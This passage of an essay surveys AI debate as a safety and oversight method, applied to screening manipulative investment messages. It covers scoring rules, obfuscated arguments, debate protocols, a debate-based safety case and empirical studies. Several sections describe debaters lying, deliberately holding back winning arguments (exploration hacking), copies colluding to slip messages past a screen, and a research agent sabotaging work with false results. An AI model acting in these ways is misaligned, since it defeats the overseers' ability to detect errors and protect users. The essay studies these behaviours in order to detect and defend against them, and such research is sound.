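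Demski and others discussed several remedies. The operator could hide from the judge which debater answered first, though the debaters might argue about who did. The operator could also have both debaters answer at the same time, but two copies of one model would often agree and leave nothing to debate. Shah, the safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky, suggested drawing new answers until they differ, or moving to another question. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, had assumed that one AI would always argue "yes" and the other "no". The judge would then have no reason to favour either, but neither debater would have chosen its claim, so the screen couldn't rely on the first speaker's claim. For screening, the operator could also force the first speaker to make a false claim in some debates, so that the judge never learns to ignore the second.

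Allowing the second speaker to concede is simpler, provided the scoring makes conceding worthwhile. Suppose conceding scores 0 and winning a challenge scores 1. The table shows the second speaker's expected score from a challenge, using the same winning chances as before.

| First speaker's claim | Chance that a challenge wins | Average score if losing costs 1 | Average score if losing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
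| True "safe" | 55% | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| True "manipulative" | 60% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| False "manipulative" | 80% | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| False "safe" | 85% | +0.70 | +0.55 |

If the penalty for losing is one point, the second speaker challenges everything. A two-point penalty leads it to challenge only the lies, but it then needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning, so it would not challenge a subtle lie that it could expose only 60 per cent of the time.

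### Demski's scoring rule and Shah's objections

The two-point penalty comes from Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which applies it to each statement instead of the whole debate. The judge assesses each statement as it arrives, so a debater keeps the point it earned for a convincing statement even if it then loses two points to a successful reply. If r is the chance of a successful reply, a convincing statement earns 1 − 2r points on average, so a debater should make it only if r is below one half. If the penalty were only one point, the average would be 1 − r, which is never negative, so debaters would keep arguing to the end, hoping to have the last word.

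Demski's case for honesty also requires that every bad argument have what Demski calls a defeater, an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person can understand. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium. If both debaters are honest, neither gains by switching to lies, because the other will refute them.

Allowing debaters to concede also lets the operator punish any lie, however it detects it, because both debaters can be honest all the time. If one debater had to defend a false answer, punishing every detected lie would stop the game from working. A drawback is that honest debaters concede early, so they get little practice at answering the lies that might come later in a debate.

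In the comments, Shah pointed out that the penalty can also silence an honest debater. Suppose the first speaker falsely calls Larkfield's email safe. The second could cite clause 14, but expects a 60 per cent chance that the first will reply with a convincing falsehood, such as claiming that the clause doesn't apply to new investors. Citing the clause is then worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 points, so the second speaker concedes and Ruth gets the email. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". To prevent this, the chance of a successful false reply would have to stay below 50 per cent in every case.

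Shah also argued that no scoring rule can help in the worst case, where every argument, honest or not, has some reply that will convince the judge. Any honest equilibrium would then have a dishonest counterpart that scored just as well. If the false replies eventually run out and the debate is long enough, the honest side gets the last word and wins, even under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Demski largely accepted this and added a note to the essay conceding that it gives little reason to prefer the new rule.

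Honesty might still be unstable. An equilibrium is weak if a player who departs from it does no worse. Under ordinary scoring, a second speaker facing a true claim loses if it concedes, and also loses if it lies and the first speaker refutes it, so it has no reason to prefer conceding. Demski noted that a debater that lied only when it would otherwise have to concede would do as well as an honest one against a perfect opponent, and better against one that sometimes missed a lie. Since training never produces perfect opponents, debaters could drift towards lying. Demski still hoped that honest refutations are easier to find than dishonest ones, even if both always exist. Honesty would then depend on how training searches for arguments, and the rules of the game couldn't guarantee it.

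Leaving zero-sum scoring also brings back the risk of collusion. In a passage that Demski quotes, Kovařík imagines a debater who has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. An operator tired of inconclusive debates might well introduce such a penalty without realising that it would discourage debaters from pointing out flaws like this.

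Under Demski's rule, the risk of losing two points gives the second speaker a reason to concede. If it can't tell whether its opponent will answer honestly, its safest policy is to concede at once, but a debater that always concedes is useless as a check. The operator would see only a long run of agreement, which two honest debaters would also produce. The operator could distinguish the two cases by planting false claims and counting how often the second speaker challenged them.

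### The advantage of speaking second

In the analysis so far, the second speaker can reply to the first, but the judge gives no extra weight to the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether an AI judge gives it extra weight. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 on which four AI models each gave a consistent answer when the wording changed. The four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then debated each other in every pairing, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

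The first speaker chose a side and the second had to take the other. Each made three statements of about 200 words. Every pair debated each question twice, with each model opening once, for 290 debates per pairing. If speaking order gave no advantage, the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 was so much stronger that it won 76 per cent of the debates overall.

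Carro and colleagues attribute this to the judge, who hears the second speaker's final statement without any reply to it, but their design allows another explanation. Before the first speaker chose a side, they described the judge to it as someone likely to disagree with its own view, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched sides to suit this description. But the actual judge had no such character and was instructed to be objective. The first speaker may therefore have picked the less convincing side in many debates, leaving the better one to its opponent. The choice of side did affect the result, since the judge chose the same side in an average of 86 per cent of the debates on a given question.

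An advantage for the second speaker wouldn't necessarily make the first dishonest. Suppose the judge ignored the arguments in half of all debates and sided with whoever spoke last. The first speaker's chances of winning would halve, from 45 and 20 per cent to 22.5 and 10 when the email is safe, and from 40 and 15 to 20 and 7.5 when it is manipulative. Both inequalities would still hold, but the smaller gaps would be harder to learn from. Telling 22.5 per cent from 10 as reliably as 45 from 20 would take about two and a half times as many debates.

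The last word is more dangerous if it helps liars more than honest debaters. Demski suggested ending debates at a random point, so that no debater could save an indefensible statement until nobody could answer it. Christiano preferred a fixed length, with a judge who doubts any late claim that isn't self-evident. In a message screen, the software could also reject new factual claims in the last statement unless they come with a quotation it can check.

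For screening, how the models chose sides matters at least as much as the order in which they spoke. Given a free choice and told to win, they often took the side they thought the judge would like. With a judge known to trust alarms, the same behaviour would produce the over-flagging described earlier. Separate debates in which both sides wrote at the same time gave some support to the idea that truth helps a debater, because all four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held beforehand. But the questions had no agreed answers, so this shows an advantage for sincerity at most, and the judge may have shared the debaters' views. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

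Carro and colleagues also told the debaters not to concede, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the same rule. A second speaker that has to argue against a true claim will sometimes win. If the rules had rewarded concessions, some of the wins that Carro and colleagues counted might have been concessions instead.

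## Flaws that neither debater can find

A second speaker may also concede a claim it believes to be false, because it can't find the mistake. Suppose Larkfield sends Ruth a 300-page prospectus with its offer. The second speaker has learned from many such documents what an inflated forecast looks like. It is almost sure that at least one of the thousands of figures behind this forecast is wrong, but it doesn't know which. The first speaker insists that every figure is sound and challenges the second speaker to name one that isn't. The judge then has little reason to side with the second speaker, even if it is right.

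The first theorem about debate avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In most of the later theory, researchers try to do without that assumption.

### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly and the judge works in polynomial time. Such a judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, so the judge can read a long question but can't search exponentially many possibilities. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves. A judge working alone can answer only the questions in P, which take polynomial time. If one AI proposes an answer for the judge to check, the range widens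 to NP. If a second AI can then object, the first can reply, and so on, the range widens to PSPACE.

One example is counting the prime numbers up to an enormous number such as 2²⁰⁰. The first speaker states the total and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second speaker says which. The first speaker then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

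To know which half has the false count, the second speaker must count the primes in that half itself, which would take roughly 10³⁰ steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reduce the judge's work further with a theorem about how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their scheme, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. If the computation has a billion steps, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which step the second debater means, and three more to check that step's result against its two inputs. The theorem shows how little human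 time a debate might need, but it still assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show whether a real debater could find the wrong step.

### What happened when people tried it

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. Their *Writeup* describes questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

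Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Some dishonest debaters dodged questions. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Others broke the problem into statements that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. Larkfield's original email works in much the same way.

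The researchers then gave the debates a structure. Each debater supported its position with two to four short claims, its opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute. Dishonest debaters responded by using vague words and deciding what those words meant only after they knew which part was under attack.

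To stop this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, before it was clear which part of the argument would be disputed. A liar must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. An AI model is easy to copy, but human debaters needed a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate to stand in for the copy. In a screening debate, the second speaker could ask a copy of the first, taken before anyone mentioned clause 14, whether the email promises that Ruth will get her money back.

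The new rules dealt with much of the evasion but not a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano called "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* (2020). As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer any of the physics questions they had studied with a long argument containing a fatal flaw that neither side could find.

To defend a false claim, F, with an argument whose flaw neither side can find, a debater can pick a statement, A, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, and only one of them is false. The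 honest debater may be certain that F is false, but it can truthfully say only that any particular step has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

An honest argument can look very similar. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, partly written honest arguments had about 30 steps, and the largest disagreement over any final step was whether it was almost certain or 96 per cent likely. If 30 independent steps are each 96 per cent likely, the conclusion has only a 29 per cent chance of being true, compared with 97 per cent if each step is 99.9 per cent likely. Barnes and Christiano thought it unreasonable to expect judges to be that sure of a step.

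A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. A physicist who has solved many similar problems might distrust an argument because they feel the approach will get messy, but they would find it hard to justify that feeling to a layperson step by step. The second speaker has the same difficulty with Larkfield's prospectus.

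This evidence comes from a small group of people arguing about physics, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, it shows that the problem also occurs outside artificial mathematical cases. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough that someone could find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

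### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the first speaker must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The second speaker reads it all and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails here because the second speaker can check every step and will eventually reach the false one. The honest side does only slightly more work than it would need to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

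They also cover questions that people disagree on. Suppose the first speaker is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the flaw is clear. If the second speaker disputes this, the operator asks a group of people. The first speaker wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters, and loses otherwise.

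The number of verdicts this takes rises with the square of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgments. It doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it may still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed judgment would take about 20 million verdicts even when the final answer is not very sensitive. A practical version would have to provide much less certainty.

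After training, people no longer take part. The operator trusts the first speaker's answer unless the second speaker points out a flaw, much as a screening debate ends when the second speaker concedes.

The drawback is that the first speaker has to write out its full argument. It could easily explain why each sentence of Ruth's short email is harmless, but for the prospectus it would have to justify thousands of figures in enough detail for a person to follow. Some of what an AI knows may not fit this format at all. It might have learned from millions of examples that a certain kind of story makes people careless with money, without having a step-by-step argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when the full argument is too long to write out, or when judges answer some of the questions wrongly.

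### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the speakers again debate only part of an argument, but the second speaker no longer has to find the flaw. This speaker, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The first speaker, called the prover, has to show that an estimate is wrong.

1. The first speaker makes its claim, and the second gives a probability that the claim is true. The first earns a small reward, which is larger on average when the second thinks its answer likely.
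2. The first speaker says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The second speaker gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply that its earlier estimate was wrong in the direction the first speaker named, the first speaker gains points. If they imply the opposite, it loses points.
4. The first speaker picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that one.
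5. When they reach a sub-claim simple enough for a person, the judge decides whether it is true. The first speaker gains points in proportion to the second's error if it named the direction correctly, and loses points if it didn't.

The stakes rise from round to round, so an honest first speaker can recover its earlier losses when it finally exposes a bad estimate.

Suppose a claim depends on ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The second speaker can consistently call the main claim almost certainly false while giving each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, because it expects one of the ten to be false. Whichever sub-claim the first speaker picks will probably be true, so the second speaker's estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If the first speaker hides a flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the error shrinks to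 about one point. The first speaker therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw. Under the older rules, the second speaker had to pick the false sub-claim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

The proof that a good enough second speaker exists starts with one that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. It then corrects that speaker's estimates wherever the first speaker could tell them apart from the truth, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find such a second speaker another way. The corrections also depend on what a particular first speaker can detect, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the first speaker commits to a strategy and the second responds to it.

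The second speaker's computation grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims it considers at once. Increasing that number from two to ten multiplies the bound in the proof by about 84 million, so the first speaker can split its claim into only a few parts at a time.

The second speaker can also undermine an honest first speaker's true claim by casting a little doubt on each of many sub-claims. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. With ρ = 4, if each sub-claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing.

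An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them among its authors. In the corrected version, a first speaker that makes false claims still does badly on average when an argument is unstable. One that makes true claims may also do badly, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe.

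The guarantee covers average accuracy over many questions, not each individual question. If the first speaker can support its true answers with stable arguments, it will answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where ε depends partly on how close the debaters come to perfect play. If one email in 1,000 is manipulative, the guarantee improves on calling every email safe only if ε is below 0.0002. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, the debaters would then have to come within a millionth of a point of their best possible scores, in a game where scores run from −1 to 1. Training on a larger share of manipulative messages would loosen this requirement, but trained debaters might still not get close enough.

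### Picking a sub-claim at random

In 2026, Li, Xun and Chen also published a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works for the same class of problems, but the second speaker doesn't have to give probabilities.

The first speaker splits its claim into sub-claims and answers each one. It loses immediately if these answers don't support the original claim. The second speaker then calculates how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in the answers, and the first speaker loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise the second speaker picks a sub-claim at random, and the first speaker must defend its answer by splitting that sub-claim. After an agreed number of levels, d, the judge decides whether the first speaker's answer to the last sub-claim is right.

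Suppose a statistical method is justified if most of the correct, published papers in a field support it. The first speaker says that two-thirds of them do. If the method isn't justified, at most half do, so the first speaker must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. The second speaker picks at random from the papers said to support the method. It has at least a one in four chance (⅙ ÷ ⅔) of picking one that the first speaker lied about, and the claim's sensitivity is 4.

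Suppose the first speaker says that 50 out of 99 papers support the method. One lie could create that majority, so a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The second speaker would have to check all 50 to be sure. If the limit is 4, the first speaker loses for relying on such a fragile argument, whether or not its claim is true. The table shows how quickly the sensitivity falls as the claimed majority grows.

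| Papers said to support the method, out of 99 | Fewest lies if most papers don't | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. The second speaker gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, because it takes 17 lies to overturn the majority, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The second speaker then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights.

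These weights also give a short proof that the protocol works. If the first speaker makes a false claim and gives answers that support it, some of those answers must be wrong, and correcting them would overturn the claim. The wrong answers together have a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so the second speaker picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same is true at every level, so the chance that the judge ends up looking at a wrong answer is at least ρ^−d.

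With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 293 independent debates would catch it with 99 per cent probability. If every claim split into 99 sub-claims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments (99³). Doubly-efficient debate could require only one human judgment, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole argument.

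*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. A first speaker with a true claim wins every debate, whatever the second speaker does, if it can answer every sub-claim and keep the sensitivity low enough. If the claim is false, the second speaker can almost certainly win at least one of the repeated debates, whatever the first speaker does. The second speaker doesn't have to know which answer is wrong or adapt to a particular opponent. It can choose an answer at random and still be almost certain of that win, though choosing one it already knew was wrong would do slightly better.

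No other protocol could do much better on the same arguments unless it used extra information about how people judge. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgments, including any that the second speaker makes for itself. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 63 judgments, compared with 293 debates. The proof works by putting the errors in the sub-claims that the checker is least likely to look at. It assumes that a protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. A protocol that exploited some pattern in those verdicts might need fewer judgments, but nobody has found a suitable pattern.

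Using only one AI doesn't avoid the difficulty. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, so they design checks for a single AI. In one set of protocols, the judge checks some of the AI's answers at random. This works if a small fraction of wrong answers wouldn't change the result, and the judge needs more checks as that fraction shrinks. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every problem. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

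### Why "safe" is harder to establish than "manipulative"

None of these papers applies its results to manipulative messages, but the results seem to pose a problem for screening. A message is safe only if every passage in it is harmless, so the claim that it is safe is a logical AND, which is false if any part is false. When an AND is true, its sensitivity equals its number of parts, which is the maximum for any claim with that many parts.

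Suppose Larkfield sends Ruth a message with 40 passages, one of which is manipulative, and the first speaker calls the message safe. A check of one random passage will find the manipulative passage one time in 40. Repeatedly splitting the message in half doesn't help. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but getting from, say, 32 passages to one takes five splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2⁵, or 32.

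The claim that a message is manipulative can rest on a single passage. If the first speaker quotes the sentence about getting money back and then clause 14, the judge can ignore everything else. If the accusation is false, the mistake must be in what the first speaker says about the quoted text, so the judge knows where to look.

| First speaker's claim about 40 passages | What would make it false | Sensitivity | Chance that one check exposes a false claim |
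|---|---|---|---|
| "All of them are harmless" | One bad passage | 40 | 2.5% |
| "Fewer than ten are slanted, and in fact none is" | Ten slanted passages | 4 | 25% |
| "This passage is manipulative" | That passage being harmless | 1 | 100% |

Manipulation that depends on several passages together widens the gap between the accuser's task and the defender's. An accuser can point to the Friday deadline and the long terms together as easily as to one passage. But 40 passages make 780 pairs, and a defender would have to show that no pair is misleading.

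A partial check is also poor evidence that a message is safe. Suppose a message of 40 passages has a 5 per cent chance of containing one bad passage, and Ruth's software withholds any message with more than about a 1 per cent chance. If the judge checks ten random passages and finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to 3.8 per cent. To bring it below the threshold, the judge would have to check 33 passages, and so read most of a message that the screen was supposed to keep from the judge.

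A capable second speaker doesn't have to search at random, and if it notices clause 14, it can quote the clause and win. The difference between the two claims therefore hardly matters for a crude fraud, but it does matter for a document like the prospectus, where both debaters may suspect a problem without being able to find it.

Used without changes, the protocol with a sensitivity limit of 4 would reject a true claim that all 40 passages are harmless. These protocols deliberately sacrifice some true claims to avoid trusting false ones, but here no long message could pass as safe. The operator could raise the limit to 40, but finding a single bad passage with 99 per cent probability would then take 182 random checks, while checking every passage once would take only 40.

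Some kinds of manipulation are easier to rule out. Suppose a political newsletter has 40 passages and can mislead readers only through the combined effect of at least ten slanted ones. If the first debater says that none is slanted, the second has at least a one in four chance of exposing a misleading newsletter by checking one passage at random. Random checks could therefore help with manipulation that builds up gradually, which short debates may miss, but not with an email in which one sentence causes all the harm.

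Accusations can also be obfuscated. A first speaker might call a harmless letter manipulative, arguing that it would lead Ruth, through 30 plausible steps, to give away her savings. That argument holds only if all 30 steps do, and its flaw could be just as hard to find. An accusation is easy to check only when the judge can see fairly directly what is wrong with the passage. An operator could therefore require accusers to make their case in a few steps, but would then miss some manipulation that takes longer to explain.

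No such rule would establish that a long message is safe. The operator would usually have to rely on a weaker claim, that a capable second speaker had looked for a problem and found none. The operator could test how strong this evidence is by planting manipulative messages. If the second speaker found 90 per cent of the planted flaws, then finding none in a new message would lower the probability of manipulation from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, which is low enough for Ruth's software to deliver the message. But the operator can plant only the kinds of manipulation it knows how to write. The second speaker might find a much smaller share of the flaws that a sender had deliberately made hard to find.

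## Whether training produces honest debaters, and what experiments show

Researchers can use planted messages to measure how many flaws a second speaker finds, but they first have to train a speaker that can find them. Debate theorems describe how debaters behave at equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, let alone an honest one.

### Four claims to defend

At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer means to use it. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, then goes on debating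 its answers and retraining it while it works. To argue that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, so that neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share doesn't grow once the system is in use.
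4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. A message screen would make most of it harder.

It is easy to check whether more training still improves the debaters. If it doesn't, they have probably settled into a stable way of playing, which is some evidence of an equilibrium, but that way of playing may not be a good one. For example, two debaters might settle into arguing only about the body of each email. Either could win more often by quoting the attachments, but neither has tried it, so Larkfield's clause 14 never comes up.

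A low error rate at equilibrium depends on the people whose judgments determine the rewards in training. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments and restrict their agent to technical questions, on which they expect people to be less biased. A message screen can't exclude value judgments, because whether Ruth would regret investing depends partly on what she values. A debater can also change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. It might use "withdraw" to mean asking for money in one place and receiving it in another, so a judge who sees only one part finds nothing wrong. UK AISI notes in its online version of the sketch that cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch relies on, does not.

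Continued retraining is meant to stop the error rate from growing, but it is enough only where the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions can't do much damage. If one decision can do at most ρ damage and there are k decisions between rounds of retraining, then ρk must be small compared with the total value at stake.

Suppose a provider screens 100,000 investment appeals, each worth about £20 to its customers, or £2 million in total. One missed fraud could cost a customer £40,000. If the provider retrains the debaters after every 1,000 appeals, ρk is £40 million, or 20 times the value at stake. Retraining after every appeal would reduce it to £40,000, or 2 per cent of that value. The customers as a group could bear that loss, but Ruth might not be able to. Retraining also requires a correct verdict on the message that got through, and she may not learn about clause 14 until she asks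 for her money back.

The fourth claim causes the most trouble for a screen. In the sketch, sabotage requires a certain number of bad actions, and the company resets the agent's datacentre between tasks to stop mistakes from building up. But a single manipulative message may be enough to do serious harm. Suppose 100 such messages arrive and the screen has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance of serious harm is 63 per cent if one miss is enough, compared with about 0.3 per cent if it takes five.

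Buhl and colleagues would use the agent's research papers only if they passed all of several debates, and a screen could apply the same rule to messages. Suppose a manipulative message has a 20 per cent chance of passing one debate and a harmless message has a 95 per cent chance. If the debates were independent, the manipulative message would pass three debates only 0.8 per cent of the time, while the harmless one would pass all three 86 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the debates probably wouldn't be independent. If no copy can detect the problem with 5 per cent of manipulative messages, those messages will get through however many debates the operator runs.

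### Debaters that hold back

Debate training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens a behaviour only when the model tries it and is rewarded. If the second speaker quotes an attachment once in 10,000 debates, it will do so only about five times in 50,000, which may be too rare for the habit to grow even if quoting wins every time.

A model might also deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a second speaker that favoured other AI systems might never accuse an AI-written message of manipulation. It would win slightly less often than it could, and the operator would have no obvious way to notice.

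Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, but they suggest several tests. One is to freeze the first speaker and keep training the second against it. If the first speaker's score barely falls, that is some evidence that it hasn't been avoiding better strategies. Another is to give a trusted model many attempts at the same task and keep the best. When screening messages, a weaker model could write 100 objections to each planted message. If its best objection regularly beat the second speaker's, the second speaker would have missed stronger objections that it should have found.

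Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that training corrected underperforming debaters more slowly when the judge was weaker or the debates were longer. This is a problem for screening because documents like Larkfield's prospectus need long debates, and the volume of mail may require a weaker judge that costs less to run.

Two debaters could also collude by both holding back. They can't both gain points this way in a zero-sum game, but they might share a goal outside the game, such as getting a particular kind of message past the screening. If they are copies of the same model, they wouldn't have to communicate, because each could predict the other's behavior from its own. UK AISI raises this possibility for copies of its research agent working on separate tasks. It also warns that a model trained to imitate human judges might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with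 the system under training.

An operator could look for collusion by replacing the second speaker with another company's model in a sample of debates. If the replacement challenged many claims that the usual speaker accepted, the operator would have a reason to investigate. Few extra challenges would be weaker evidence against collusion, since even models from different companies can share blind spots.

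### What debate does for a judge's accuracy

Training can reliably reward honesty only if debates help judges to some degree. Several early tests used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two AI debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge read the debate but not the story, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

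This resembles a screening debate in an important way, since the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. But debate may help simply because the judge learns what is in the text. Researchers therefore compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Julian Michael described an AI judge that accepted its adviser's answer about 90 per cent of the time. A judge that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would be right only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so debate can beat consultancy merely by presenting an objection to a judge that accepts most advice.

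*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the source text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

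*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. The table compares debate with a version in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

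| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

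Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't predict which pairs benefited. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version that adds a maths task, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

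Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This improvement matters most for a screen, because approving a wrong solution is like calling a manipulative message safe. But a judge that hasn't read Ruth's email can check little more than whether a quotation is genuine.

Letting the judge check a few facts could even make matters worse. The judge might ask the software whether Larkfield's past returns are genuine, learn that they are, and side with the speaker who mentioned them, although the returns have nothing to do with clause 14. A judge who can ask only a few questions has to know which facts matter, and the debaters often disagree about that.

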